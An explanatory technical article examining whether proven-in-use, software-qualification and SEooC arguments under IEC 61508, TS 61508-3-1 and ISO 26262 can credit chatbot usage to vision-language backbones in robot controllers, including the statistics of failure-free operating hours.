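# Proven-in-use and safety-element-out-of-context arguments for vision-language models in robots

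## The case for crediting chatbot use to a robot's vision-language model

A vision-language model is a neural network trained on images and text that produces text, or internal features, from both. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) gives image captioning and visual question answering as typical tasks. Most people know these models as chatbots that accept photographs. For example, someone uploads a picture of a fuse box and asks which switch has tripped. Robot makers now build controllers from the same models.

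The old "proven in use" rule from safety engineering might apply to this reuse. Under IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related control systems, an element qualifies when documented past operation shows that dangerous faults in its design are unlikely enough. ISO 26262, the corresponding standard for road vehicles, has a similar rule. A popular vision-language model has already been used a great deal, and a robot maker might reasonably want to count that use as evidence of safety.

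### How a chatbot's model ends up inside a robot

A vision-language-action model is a robot controller made by extending a pretrained vision-language model, called the backbone, to output actions. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), almost every current controller of this type connects the image encoder and language network of a vision-language model to an action output module. The language network typically has 2 to 7 billion parameters in open systems and many more in closed ones. Earlier designs such as RT-2 and OpenVLA produced actions the way a chatbot produces words, one discrete token at a time. Most current designs add a smaller network, the action expert, that turns the backbone's internal features into continuous motion.

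π0.7, a controller that the company Physical Intelligence described in April 2026, is a good worked example. Its backbone began as Gemma 3, an open Google model with 4 billion parameters, 400 million of them in the image encoder. To this, as Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) report in *π0.7*, the company added an action expert of 860 million parameters. While the robot works, the controller receives images from several cameras, the positions of the robot's joints and a written instruction such as "clean up the kitchen", usually with a smaller step such as "open the fridge door". The backbone processes all this, and the action expert draws on the backbone's activations to produce a short run of future movements. The robot often carries out only the first part of the run before the controller computes another. A separate image generator, which also started as an off-the-shelf model, can supply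 pictures of how the scene should look a moment later. With this arrangement the robot folds laundry and makes espresso. Physical Intelligence did not leave the backbone as Google released it, though: the company trained it further on robot data.

The backbone matters to safety because the action expert relies on it for information about the scene. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) examined π0.5, an earlier Physical Intelligence controller, and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7, and points out that their action experts have access to the scene only through the backbone's features. If the backbone fails to register a hand beside the bread knife, the action expert has no other way to detect the hand.

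Other current systems also derive from general-purpose models, some through more intermediate steps. GR00T N1.7, which NVIDIA offers for humanoid robots, uses a backbone called Cosmos-Reason2-2B. The model page for NVIDIA's *Cosmos-Reason2* lists its base as Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct, a general-purpose model from Alibaba. *Qwen-VLA* (2026) describes a controller built directly on Alibaba's later Qwen3.5. Google's Gemini Robotics ER 2 is even closer to a general-purpose product, since its model card (Google DeepMind, 2026) lists Gemini 3.5 Flash as the underlying model. ER 2 plans and converses but leaves movement to a vision-language-action model, as Hansen and Xu (2026) explain in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*.

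### Functional safety and two kinds of failure

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control system working correctly. It covers a circuit that stops a robot arm when somebody comes too close, but not a guard rail, which protects people without a control system. The action the circuit is specified to perform, stopping the arm, is a safety function. A dangerous failure is one that prevents the safety function from working when it is needed, so that the arm keeps moving towards somebody's hand, for example. An arm that halts for no reason is a nuisance, but that is not a dangerous failure.

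IEC 61508 grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, with 4 the strictest. For functions that act often or continuously, SIL 1 allows fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours on average. Each further level cuts that rate tenfold, so SIL 4 allows fewer than one per 100 million hours. ISO 26262 uses a separate scale, the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which runs from A to D, with D the strictest, and does not convert exactly to SIL. Engineers assign an ASIL by judging how severe the harm could be, how often the vehicle is in a situation where the harm could happen, and how well the driver or others could still avert it.

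Those hourly rates come from hardware such as relays, valves and circuit boards, where many failures are random. Nobody can predict when a particular contact will corrode or a transistor will break down, but a manufacturer who tests enough of them can estimate the failure rate, and fitting two in parallel helps because they seldom fail together. Software doesn't wear out, so its failures are systematic. They originate in specification, design or training and recur whenever the triggering conditions recur. A network that misses a hand in a grey oven glove under a dim lamp will tend to miss it again under the same conditions, and so will a backup copy of the network.

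Because duplication gives little protection against systematic failures, the standards mostly address them by controlling how software is developed. A higher SIL requires more rigorous methods of specification, design, review and testing, and developers must keep records showing that they used them. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes the usual order of work, in which engineers analyse the hazards, assess the risks, decide on mitigations and write safety requirements before designing the system and verifying it against those requirements.

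A general-purpose vision-language model reverses that order. Its developers finished it before anyone had analysed the hazards of the robot that would contain it, so they had no requirement about hands and knives to design to. Writing one afterwards is difficult. The National Academies report observes that the data, in effect, specify what a learned component should do, that such a specification is always incomplete, and that nobody knows how to state formally what it means for a car to be present in an image. Verification therefore has to rely on testing. Such software needs a special route into a safety function because the normal route depends on records that its developers never produced and can't produce now.

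Many robots can avoid the problem. If a conventional laser scanner stops the arm whenever a person enters the cell, the robot's vision-language model can be quite unreliable without defeating that safety function. But a scanner measures distance, and some hazards depend on meaning. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, note that a physical safety filter cannot infer that handing someone a knife is dangerous in a given context, and they cite the rule that a soft toy must not go on a hot stove. A robot that has to stop for such hazards needs something that recognises them, and a vision-language model is the obvious candidate. Kim and colleagues want separate modules outside the main model to enforce safety, but some of the monitors they survey are themselves language models, so the question of how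 to trust one remains.

### Which standards apply to a robot

IEC 61508 is the parent standard, written for any industry. For machinery, two standards cover the reliability of safety functions in more practical terms: IEC 62061, which uses SILs, and ISO 13849, which uses "performance levels" from a to e. ISO 10218 covers industrial robots. It sets out which safety functions they need and relies on the two machinery standards for how dependable those functions must be. ISO 10218 doesn't cover household and other service robots, even though many demonstrations of the new controllers take place in kitchens.

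The scope statement of IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2021), which is IEC 62061 with amendments up to March 2026, describes the standard as a sector standard within the framework of IEC 61508 and excludes the design of complex programmable electronic subsystems. An integrator (the company that assembles the robot and its safety functions into a working system) can use IEC 62061 to combine finished subsystems, but has to turn to IEC 61508 to design the computer and the neural network that would detect the hand.

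ISO 26262 covers road vehicles, so it applies directly to the vision-language-action models that drive cars. It applies to warehouse and kitchen robots only by analogy, as a source of well-developed ideas about reusing components. A robot maker who followed it exactly would still have to satisfy the machinery standards.

### What the usage figures count

OpenAI said in July 2026 that it had more than 1 billion active users (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, 2026). In early December, the Chinese news site DoNews relayed a Bloomberg report that ChatGPT alone had passed 1.2 billion weekly users, more than 100 million of them paying (*ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*).

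Those are counts of users, but the natural unit for a safety claim is the demand, which is one occasion when a function has to act. For a model, a demand is one input that needs an output. A weekly user who uploaded fifty photographs and one who asked for a rhyme each add one to the total, and the total does not show which version of the model answered them.

ChatGPT generates 1.5 billion pictures a week, according to *ChatGPT周活跃用户达12亿，搜索量达谷歌五分之一*, a machine-written DoNews summary of remarks by Adam Fry, who runs OpenAI's consumer products. But a robot needs a model to interpret pictures, and the figures Fry gave don't include how many images users sent in. If we assume that one in a hundred of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users uploads one photograph a week, the service would receive roughly 12 million image demands a week, or over 600 million a year.

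A more basic problem is that none of the controllers described above has a ChatGPT model as its backbone. They descend from Gemma, Qwen and Gemini. ChatGPT's usage figures therefore show how popular chatbots are, but they add no operating history for the vision-language model inside π0.7 or GR00T.

For open models such as Gemma and Qwen, the nearest public measure of demands is the download counter on Hugging Face, the site that distributes many of them. It counts requests for a model's files. An automated test that downloads the files again every night raises the count with hardly any real use, while a company that downloads a model once and serves a million customers barely raises it. The counter can therefore greatly overstate or understate demands, and it doesn't record what people asked the model or whether the answers were right.

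### The argument in five premises

None of this sinks the case for credit. It does mean that a careful advocate would not rest the case on a headline about a billion users. Stated properly, the argument has five premises:

1. The standards admit a learned model as a candidate for this type of credit (admissibility).
2. There has been enough use (quantity).
3. The robot runs the same element that people used (sameness).
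4. People saw and recorded the failures that occurred (record).
5. Past use resembles the use that the robot will make of the model (relevance).

The advocate can argue that a trained network is admissible because, in operation, it is ordinary software, a fixed set of numbers and a program that multiplies them. Training is part of development, and proven in use exists for elements whose development cannot supply the usual evidence. If verifying a learned component has to rest on testing anyway, as the National Academies report concludes, then years of operation with real users look like the largest test anyone has run.

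Advocates are most confident about the amount of use. Even a small share of a major chatbot's traffic would amount to hundreds of millions of images a year, and the backbones that robots use come from widely distributed model families. A provider that serves its own model also has server logs, so it could count demands exactly instead of relying on guesses about users. Google, for instance, could in principle count the images that Gemini 3.5 Flash has processed.

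The case for crediting chatbot use is that the robot recognises a hand with nearly the same component the chatbot used. Developers build these controllers from a pretrained backbone because they want to keep what it has already learned, and several have designed their training to protect it. In π0.7, Ai and colleagues stop the action expert's training signal from altering the backbone, although other training on robot data still does. *Qwen-VLA* likewise presents its separate action expert as a way to preserve the backbone's pretrained capabilities.

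The advocate would argue that a chatbot's failures are well recorded because few industrial components have had so many observers. A user who asks what is in a photograph can usually see the photograph, and so is well placed to notice a wrong answer. Users press the thumbs-down button, complain in public and post the funnier mistakes, while providers keep logs and run teams that look for errors.

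Relevance may be the most interesting of the five because the breadth of chatbot use is an advantage here, even though it looks careless to a safety engineer. Robots in homes and workshops encounter objects that no designer listed. The public has already photographed a vast range of such objects, in bad light and from odd angles, and asked chatbots what they were. A laboratory's test set could hardly match that variety. Kim and colleagues describe recognising previously unseen objects without retraining as one of the main reasons for using these models in robots, so a record of correct answers across the public's photographs would be relevant to the ability the robot needs.

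The premises must all hold together for the same element. A billion demands provide no credit if they were made on a different model or if nobody recorded the errors. A perfect record of naming dog breeds would also be little evidence that the model can reliably recognize hands near blades.

If the argument fails, ISO 26262 has two other routes. Software component qualification is a procedure for showing that an existing component is fit for reuse in a safety-related system. Alternatively, a supplier can follow the standard to develop a safety element out of context (SEooC), which is designed for an assumed use rather than a particular vehicle. The integrator then checks the supplier's assumptions against the real system.

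## What IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 require of a proven-in-use claim

The admissibility premise is that a learned model can be considered for credit from past use under the standards. Neither IEC 61508 nor ISO 26262 explicitly excludes neural networks from its proven-in-use rules, so an advocate can at least make the claim. The model must then meet the conditions that apply to every candidate, and a model built to answer any question about any picture has trouble meeting most of them.

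### Three routes for software that already exists

Under the formal definition of proven in use in Part 4 of IEC 61508, the operating experience must be with a specific configuration of the element, so years of use of one Gemma release don't automatically count for the next. Dangerous systematic faults must also be unlikely enough for every safety function using the element to reach its required SIL. How unlikely they must be therefore depends on the robot's safety function. An error rate of one in fifty may be tolerable for chatbot captions but is too high for detecting hands in a function that stops a blade.

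Part 3 covers software. Clause 7.4.2.12 of its 2010 edition, which is still in force, offers three routes for existing software that has to carry out all or part of a safety function:

- Route 1S, compliant development: the developer followed IEC 61508 when writing the software.
- Route 2S, proven in use: past operation supplies the evidence.
- Route 3S, assessment of non-compliant development: somebody examines the finished software and assembles the missing evidence afterwards.

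Whichever route the supplier takes, the element also needs a safety manual that describes it precisely enough for an assessor to judge the safety functions that depend on it.

Route 1S is not available to a model whose developers never worked to the standard. Route 3S requires, among other things, a requirements specification for the new application and a documented review of all parts of the design and code. An engineer can review the program that runs the network, but the backbone of π0.7 also contains 4 billion learned numbers, and nobody has reviewed a set of that size the way programmers review code. Route 3S also requires evidence that functions the robot doesn't need cannot interfere with the one it does, and a chatbot's model has an enormous number of unneeded functions. That leaves Route 2S, under which a history of use can replace the missing development records.

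The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 comes closest to banning AI in Part 3's table of design techniques, where one line advises against artificial intelligence for fault correction from SIL 2 upwards. Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, connect that advice with dynamic reconfiguration, meaning software that changes itself while it operates. A backbone with fixed weights doesn't change itself, and detecting a hand isn't fault correction, so the line does not settle whether such a model is acceptable. Morikawa and Matsubara also believe that the standards forbid or strongly discourage safety requirements with probabilistic behaviour. If they are right, that is a bigger obstacle, because developers describe a recognition model's performance by its error rate.

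### What "clearly restricted" would mean for a general-purpose model

Part 3 refers to clause 7.4.10 of Part 2 for the details of Route 2S. That clause requires "clearly restricted and specified functionality" before it addresses the evidence from operation. A pressure transmitter easily meets the functionality requirement. It converts pressure into a signal, and its data sheet states the pressure range and the signal's accuracy.

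A general-purpose vision-language model has neither a restricted nor a specified function. People value it because they can ask about a fuse box, a rash or a street sign without anyone having planned for the question. The advocate cited this breadth as a strength when arguing for relevance, but under clause 7.4.10 it disqualifies the model, as it stands, from a proven-in-use claim.

An integrator could restrict the model's function from outside. For example, the robot could send the model only one fixed question, whether a person's hand is within reach of the blade, and software around the model could accept only "yes" or "no" and stop the arm on anything but a clear "no". The function would then be restricted and also partly specified, to the extent that anyone can specify what a hand looks like.

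The operating history then has to belong to the restricted function. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2016), a supplement on reusing software, states in a note that a "reused software function" means a function at the level of the requirements specification, not a construct in a programming language. Under this note, the credit has to come from past occasions on which the software performed the specified function. Billions of successful runs are therefore not enough by themselves, although the advocate was right that a trained network runs as ordinary software. Chatbots have rarely been asked whether a hand is within reach of a blade, so they have little history of performing that function.

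An advocate of the proven-in-use claim could reply that many other tasks involved recognising hands, and that a provider might search its logs for pictures with hands in them. Those logs could provide some evidence of the ability, but they wouldn't show whether the model answers the robot's question as reliably as it answered "what am I holding?" Using only those pictures would also exclude nearly all the traffic that made the argument attractive.

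### The conditions for software, one by one

IEC published the supplement TS 61508-3-1 in 2016 because Part 3 of IEC 61508, which covers software, takes its proven-in-use conditions from Part 2, which excludes software from its scope. The supplement sets out explicit conditions for software, which IEC intended to replace the Route 2S wording in the next edition. These conditions apply only to safety functions of SIL 1 or SIL 2.

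The table sets the main conditions against a vision-language model whose history consists of chatbot use.

| Condition in TS 61508-3-1 | Status | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| The safety function needs no more than SIL 2 | Met for many robot functions | Robot safety functions often need SIL 2 or an equivalent |
| A description exists, meets Part 3's rules for a software safety specification and covers the previous use | Unmet | Model cards list abilities and test scores, not safety requirements |
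| Documents cover all claimed combinations of input data, execution sequence and timing that will occur in the new use | Unmet | Camera pictures practically never repeat |
| Those combinations occurred in past use with the same relative frequency | Unmet | Chatbot users choose their pictures; a robot's cameras run all the time |
| Evidence shows that the documentation is complete | Unclear | A provider may hold full logs of its own service, but nobody does for a downloadable model |
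| Someone has analysed and tested the element together with its hardware | Unclear | The integrator could still do this |
| Hardware and demand profiles are identical in past and intended use | Unmet | Chatbots run in data centres and answer people who choose when to ask |

The SIL limit may well allow a function that stops a robot arm near a person's hand, because the 2011 edition of ISO 10218 set SIL 2, or performance level d, as the default for the safety-related controls of industrial robots. An integrator who needed SIL 3 could not use TS 61508-3-1.

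The description is harder to provide because it has to satisfy clause 7.2 of Part 3, which requires software safety requirements to be clear, precise, verifiable and testable. A provider could write a longer model card, but it would only describe what the model tends to do after the model is built. A safety specification would have to state, for example, the smallest visible part of a hand that the model must detect, at what distance and in how much light. Hands are as hard to specify as the cars in the National Academies' example.

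No software that processes photographs can meet the condition on input combinations if it is read literally. A colour picture of only 224 by 224 pixels, with 256 levels for each of three colours, can take more than 10^360,000 different values. No picture from the robot's camera will match one in a chatbot's logs pixel for pixel. A note in TS 61508-3-1 seems to address this kind of problem. It warns that proven in use "could be difficult" to demonstrate when the inputs are analogue data, and a camera picture is digitised analogue data.

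Another note makes this somewhat easier by suggesting a mathematical partition of the input data. The integrator would sort possible inputs into classes and show that past use covered each one. Ten kinds of glove, five levels of light, six viewing angles, four distances and twenty backgrounds would give 24,000 classes. That number is manageable given hundreds of millions of images a year, and a provider could in principle count the examples in each class.

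A partition only helps if the software treats everything in a class alike. An engineer can check this in conventional code. If a program only compares a temperature with 80 degrees, then 20 and 60 degrees take the same path, and a successful run at one is good evidence for the other. An engineer cannot read such boundaries from a neural network. It may recognise one grey glove in dim light and miss another that a person could barely tell apart from it. Morikawa and Matsubara conclude that engineers cannot apply traditional tests based on equivalence classes and boundary values to learned components. An integrator can still count successes within each class, but the result is a statistical estimate, and its usefulness depends on how much use there has been and how closely that use matches the robot's.

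The integrator also cannot exclude difficult inputs from the claim and then ignore them, because input combinations outside the claim must satisfy a separate clause of TS 61508-3-1. A kitchen robot's camera, for example, will capture objects that no one listed in the claim.

Sequence and timing also cause problems. TS 61508-3-1 restricts the use of existing software because hidden internal states can change how it executes even when the documented inputs are the same. A chatbot's answer can depend on the earlier conversation, on provider instructions that the user never sees, and on deliberate randomness in choosing words. A robot maker can remove the randomness and fix the instructions, but the model then runs under conditions that the chatbot record does not describe. TS 61508-3-1 also mentions simple limits on the fastest and slowest possible execution. A three-second response is acceptable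 when someone asks a chatbot about a fuse box, but it is too slow for stopping a blade.

The hardware condition covers the processor, memory, clock and bus. Robots that run the model on an onboard computer fail it because their hardware differs from the provider's. Different chips can add numbers in a different order and round them differently, and makers often store a model's weights at lower precision so that it fits on a robot. These differences seldom matter when one answer scores well above the others, but they can change the answer when the scores are close. A robot that sent its pictures to the provider's data centre would come closer to identical hardware, but its safety function would stop working whenever it lost its internet connection.

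The condition on analysis and testing is the easiest to meet. The integrator has to state a goal for each set of test runs, carry out the tests, estimate how much confidence they give, and show that this confidence suits the goal. Existing tests can count towards meeting the condition. An integrator could do this for a hand detector with a few months of work and a large collection of kitchen pictures. But such testing would be new evidence about the model in its new job, and the conditions require it in addition to the operating history.

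An integrator can reasonably object to the word "identical" because TS 61508-3-1 is a technical specification, which IEC publishes when a subject is still developing or agreement on a full standard is out of reach. The 2010 standard itself still refers to clause 7.4.10 of Part 2, which accepts conditions of use that are the same as before or sufficiently close, provided the differences are analysed. This is a more sensible test for a camera, but the clause also requires clearly restricted and specified functionality, which is another obstacle for the integrator.

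### How ISO 26262 handles the same claim

For vehicles, clause 14 of ISO 26262-8:2018 sets out the "proven in use argument", an alternative way to comply when reusing an existing item or element that has field data. The clause is less restrictive than TS 61508-3-1 in two ways. The past and future products must have very high commonality but need not be identical, and the clause covers every ASIL up to D, although the evidence required rises steeply with the level.

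A proven-in-use argument under ISO 26262 begins with the candidate, which may be a whole vehicle system, a component, a piece of software or a document such as a specification. The person making the argument must identify the candidate and its internal parts, describe its interfaces, functions, performance and operating environment, and give its earlier safety requirements and ASILs where these exist. An open model such as Gemma is easy to identify, because a hash of its files can identify the exact version. Its functions and performance are harder to describe, for the reasons given earlier. It had no earlier safety requirements, because nobody used it for a safety function when it was a chatbot.

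Clause 14 also covers changes to the candidate's specification, design or implementation, and changes to its environment, such as installation in a different vehicle or beside different components. An engineer has to analyse each change and show that the field data still apply. Changes to configuration or calibration data count too if they affect safety-related behaviour. This part of ISO 26262 was not written with neural networks in mind, but a model's weights are data that determine its behaviour, and it would be odd to treat altered weights more leniently than an altered braking curve. Turning a chatbot's backbone into part of a driving controller usually alters the weights, always alters the environment, and introduces a safety requirement where there was none. The clause permits such changes, but the engineer must explain why the old data still apply, and there is no generally accepted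 way to do that for a retrained network.

The candidate must also have been under configuration and change management throughout its period of service, so that each failure can be traced to a known version. A careful provider probably meets this condition for its own service, but an outsider who sees only the product name can't confirm it. The provider could resolve this uncertainty by opening its records to an assessor.

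Field monitoring is the weakest point, and chatbot providers do not currently meet this condition. Clause 14 counts failures that were reported to the manufacturer, were caused by the candidate and could have led to the violation of a safety goal. A safety goal is a top-level requirement from the vehicle's hazard analysis, such as not accelerating towards a pedestrian. Chatbots have no such goals. If a model describes a street scene and leaves out a child at the kerb, the user may not care, and the provider has no reason to record the answer as a safety incident. Someone would have to review old conversations and decide which omissions would have been dangerous in a moving car.

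ISO 26262 has a separate procedure, in clause 12, for qualifying existing software components. This procedure does not depend on field data in the way a proven-in-use claim does.

### A published argument in favour

Morikawa (Witz) and Matsubara (Nagoya University) think proven in use is acceptable for learned components in safety-critical systems. They compared five ways of making such a component comply with the functional safety standards: a separate monitor, three or more redundant models, an assessed development process, a measured rate of dangerous failures, and proven in use. They scored each from 0 to 3 on four kinds of cost and difficulty, where lower is better.

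Proven in use scored 1 for the work of recording and evaluating data, 0 for extra hardware, 1 for difficulty and 3 for the work after retraining. Its total of 5 tied with the measured failure rate for the lowest. The monitor and the assessed process each totaled 7, and redundancy totaled 11. Morikawa and Matsubara call proven in use the cheapest and easiest of the five.

Those scores measure effort, not the strength of the resulting safety evidence, and Morikawa and Matsubara call them rough. They also argue only briefly for admitting learned components, saying that proven in use should be acceptable here because many safety standards have accepted the concept. This needs more argument, since the standards accepted it together with conditions on specification and configuration. Elsewhere in the paper, they explain that the requirements for a learned component, including its inputs and outputs,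 are hard to specify clearly, but Route 2S requires a clear specification. Their list of proven-in-use documents includes the 2010 clause and ISO 26262's clause 14 but omits TS 61508-3-1, which has the strictest software conditions.

For robots, the condition Morikawa and Matsubara attach to a proven-in-use claim matters more than their scores. The software binary and the processor must stay unchanged over a long period of use, a year or more by their reading of IEC 61508, and "relearning is not allowed". They consider this a serious practical drawback because it stops developers from improving the component or moving it to newer chips. The drawback is worse for a robot maker, because Physical Intelligence trained π0.7's Gemma backbone further on robot data, and under this rule Gemma's history of use could not count as evidence for the controller. Morikawa and Matsubara favour combining explanation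 techniques with the measured failure rate.

The admissibility premise therefore holds only in a weak form. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 allows a proven-in-use claim to be made for a learned component, and at least two specialists in the field would allow it too. A frozen network with a year of recorded service in one narrow task might have a reasonable case at SIL 1. A general-purpose model whose record comes from chatbot users does not, because it fails conditions unrelated to how it was made.

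### Where the third edition stands

IEC is preparing a new edition of IEC 61508. IEC's 2026 project entries for Parts 1 and 7 show that voting on their final drafts closed on 13 November 2026 and list the new edition as still in development. The entry for Part 3, which covers software, shows that its final draft reached the formal approval stage on 1 June 2026. The *Standards Development* page of the 61508 Association, a British industry group, gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. Until then, the 2010 edition applies, together with TS 61508-3-1.

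The new edition should allow proven-in-use claims above the present ceiling of SIL 2. IEC's 2025 voting draft of Part 3 moves the requirements of TS 61508-3-1 into the main text and extends them to systematic capability 3 and 4. Systematic capability measures confidence that an element is free enough of design faults for use at the corresponding SIL.

Part 7 has a revised Annex D on proven in use, with new wording, explanations and examples. The contents list in IEC's 2025 draft of Part 7 shows a section on when operating history is an effective guide to future use, and another on difficulties with statistical models of software. The annex also has tables of how much failure-free operation a given claim needs, and a short section on Route 2S. The annex is informative, so it gives guidance and adds no requirements.

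None of these requirements were written with AI in mind. The Part 3 draft mentions AI only in its scope statement, which refers readers to other documents.

### The AI classes and the documents behind them

The main one is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), better known as TR 5469, a technical report on functional safety and AI. It sorts AI technology into three classes according to how far the existing safety standards can cope with it:

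- Class I: developers can build and review the technology under the existing functional safety standards.
- Class II: the existing standards don't fully suffice, but developers can identify further methods that reduce the risk enough.
- Class III: the existing standards don't suffice, and nobody can identify a set of methods that would.

A separate scale of usage levels describes what the AI does in the system. A model that decides by itself whether to stop the arm is at the most demanding level. A model that steers the arm while a conventional laser scanner handles stopping is much lower, because it is not part of the safety function. For technology that existing standards can't cover directly, TR 5469 divides building and running a model into three stages and derives acceptance criteria for them. A robot maker who downloads an open model usually has no access to its training data, so they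 can check little of the earlier stages.

The third edition adopts the classes under the name "software technology classes", but its drafts appear inconsistent about whether the standard covers class III software. BSI, the British standards body, published a draft of Part 1 for comment. Its scope covers class I algorithms, and class II algorithms in combination with additional requirements from ISO/IEC TS 22440, but it mentions class III only in a note on the hardware that runs the algorithms. BSI's page for Part 3, however, gives a scope that names all three classes. The final text may resolve this.

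Peter Ladkin, a specialist in system safety, objects to how TR 5469 describes AI. The report divides an AI capability into a model, which contains knowledge, and an algorithm, which uses the model to produce, for example, a prediction. *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (Ladkin, 2024) calls such a model an oracle and shows that adaptive flight control doesn't fit this description. In NASA's experiments with a modified F-15, a neural network helped to control the aircraft and could compensate for lost control surfaces. The network produced commands rather than predictions, and the part corresponding to the "algorithm" itself contained the learned knowledge. TR 5469 suggests that engineers can often treat the algorithm much like a conventional software library. In adaptive control, that would mean treating the most safety-critical component as a routine one. Ladkin adds that the report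 never defines "model" or "algorithm", the terms on which its whole account depends.

Ladkin's paper explicitly leaves out large language models, but the distinction applies fairly well to robots. A vision-language model that answers whether a hand is near the blade is an oracle in Ladkin's sense. To judge its safety, an engineer would have to know which questions the robot sends it and whether it answers them accurately. A complete vision-language-action controller is closer to the F-15. Its action expert is a learned network and its output is movement, so TR 5469's division has no obvious category for it.

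A general-purpose vision-language model can't belong to class I, because it lacks the specification that the existing standards start from. Whether it belongs to class II or III depends on the job. Class II might be justified if the model answers one yes-or-no question about hands from a fixed camera above a bread slicer, is tested on a large set of pictures and is supervised by a simple circuit. If the job is to stop the robot whenever anything dangerous is about to happen, class III seems right, because nobody can list the dangers and so nobody can say which tests would be enough. The advocate's case relies on the model's ability to deal with objects that no designer listed, which points towards class III.

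Even the developer of the bread-slicer detector would have to wait for part of the guidance. The class II rules in the draft of Part 1 depend on ISO/IEC TS 22440, *Artificial intelligence*. Part 3 of that specification, which is meant to contain worked examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

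## How much failure-free use a claim needs

The quantity premise is that people have used these models enough for the record to count as evidence. IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 both give figures for how much use is enough, and most of the figures follow from one short calculation. To look at quantity alone, this section generously assumes that the provider's log contains every failure and that the robot's camera captures the same mix of pictures as chatbot users upload.

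### From a clean record to a failure probability

*IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling*, a chapter on the standard's reliability measures, explains why statistics can apply to systematic failures. The software always fails on certain inputs, but chance determines when those inputs arrive. For example, a model that misses every grey oven glove under a dim lamp fails as often as somebody wears one in that light.

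The same reasoning works for neural networks. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, define a network's error as the total probability of the inputs it gets wrong, and equate this with IEC 61508's probability of failure on demand. That last step conflicts with the chapter on modes of operation, because the standard's per-demand measure formally concerns a function being unavailable, not giving a wrong answer. According to the same chapter, the hourly measure does match the statistics exactly.

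Suppose each demand fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n demands all succeed is (1 − p)^n, which is very close to e^(−pn) when p is small. This chance falls to 0.05 when pn = ln 20, or about 3. If p were above about 3/n, a run of n successes would have less than a 1 in 20 chance, so an engineer who has seen n demands and no failures can claim with 95% confidence that p is below about 3/n. At 99% confidence the bound is about 4.6/n, because ln 100 is about 4.6.

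After 300 demands without a failure, the probability of failure per demand is below 1% at 95% confidence. For a function that acts continuously, the failure rate after T failure-free hours is below 3/T per hour at 95% confidence and below 4.6/T at 99%.

A record with some failures can still support a claim, but it has to be longer. Analog Devices' *The Math Behind Proven in Use* explains the formula in clause 14 of ISO 26262-8. The required service time is the target mean time to failure multiplied by χ²/2. Here χ² is the value of the chi-square distribution at the chosen confidence with 2f + 2 degrees of freedom, and f is the number of failures. With no failures and 95% confidence, χ² is 5.99, and half of that is the 3 in the rule above. One failure raises the multiplier to about 4.7, and ten raise it to about 17.

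Some assessors won't accept any systematic failure and want the supplier to fix it and restart the count of failure-free use, a view Daniels and Tudor (2022) take in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*. If a program runs for 10,000 hours, fails ten times and has all ten defects fixed, it has no known defects left, but they would expect different ones to appear in the next 10,000 hours.

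### The hours each level requires

*Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) applies the rule to the upper limit of each SIL. For road vehicles, *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) gives the incident-rate limits that a proven-in-use candidate must meet. The limits for the two strictest levels are 10 fit for ASIL C and 1 fit for ASIL D, where one fit is one failure per billion hours. The table's service hours for those two levels come from the clause 14 formula.

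| Level | Limit on failures per hour | Confidence | Failure-free hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 95% | 300,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1 million | 95% | 3 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10 million | 95% | 30 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100 million | 95% | 300 million |
| ASIL C | 1 in 100 million | 70% | 120 million |
| ASIL D | 1 in 1 billion | 70% | 1.2 billion |

ISO 26262 requires only 70% confidence, so it multiplies by 1.2 where Ladkin and Littlewood multiply by 3. At that level χ² is 2.41, and half of it is about 1.2. In Analog Devices' example, a limit of one failure in 10 million hours requires 12 million hours of failure-free service. This test is fairly lenient, because a component whose true failure rate is exactly at the limit has a 30% chance of passing, compared with 5% under the stricter rule.

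Annex D of Part 7 of the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, which Daniels and Tudor reproduce, requires ten times as many hours at each SIL as the table shows. At 95% confidence, it requires 3 million hours for SIL 1 and 3 billion for SIL 4. Each SIL covers a tenfold range of failure rates, and the annex uses the lowest rate in the range, while Ladkin and Littlewood use the highest. Analog Devices suggests this is because a component is only part of a safety function and should account for perhaps a tenth of the permitted failures. That reasoning suits a robot, whose camera, computer and brakes can also fail.

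Part 7 also contains older criteria in clause C.2.10.1. Morikawa and Matsubara list period of use, failure rate and number of operations among the quantities that this clause and ISO 26262's clause 14 set. Criteria based on hours and years can demand less use than the statistics require. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) reports that the railway signalling standard EN 50129 recommends 1 million hours of operation and at least two years' experience with different equipment for SIL 3 and 4. By the 3/T rule, a million failure-free hours support only SIL 1. EN 50129 also calls for safety analysis and detailed documentation, so the hours are presumably not meant to be sufficient alone.

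For functions that act less than once a year, IEC 61508 has a separate scale based on failures per demand. On that scale, SIL 1 allows almost one failure in ten demands, and Ladkin and Littlewood require only 30 clean demands to show that a system meets it. A vision-language model that was wrong 1% of the time could easily do so. But a robot that slices bread near people has to stop for hands many times a day, so the hourly scale applies to it. Spotting a fire in the workshop might count as a rare demand, but the record would then have to include about 30 fires. Bertrand Ricque of the French defence company Sagem wrote in a mailing-list message (Ricque, *RE : Qualifying SW as "proven in use"*, 2013) that most industrial safety systems meet so few demands that there is little to extrapolate from.

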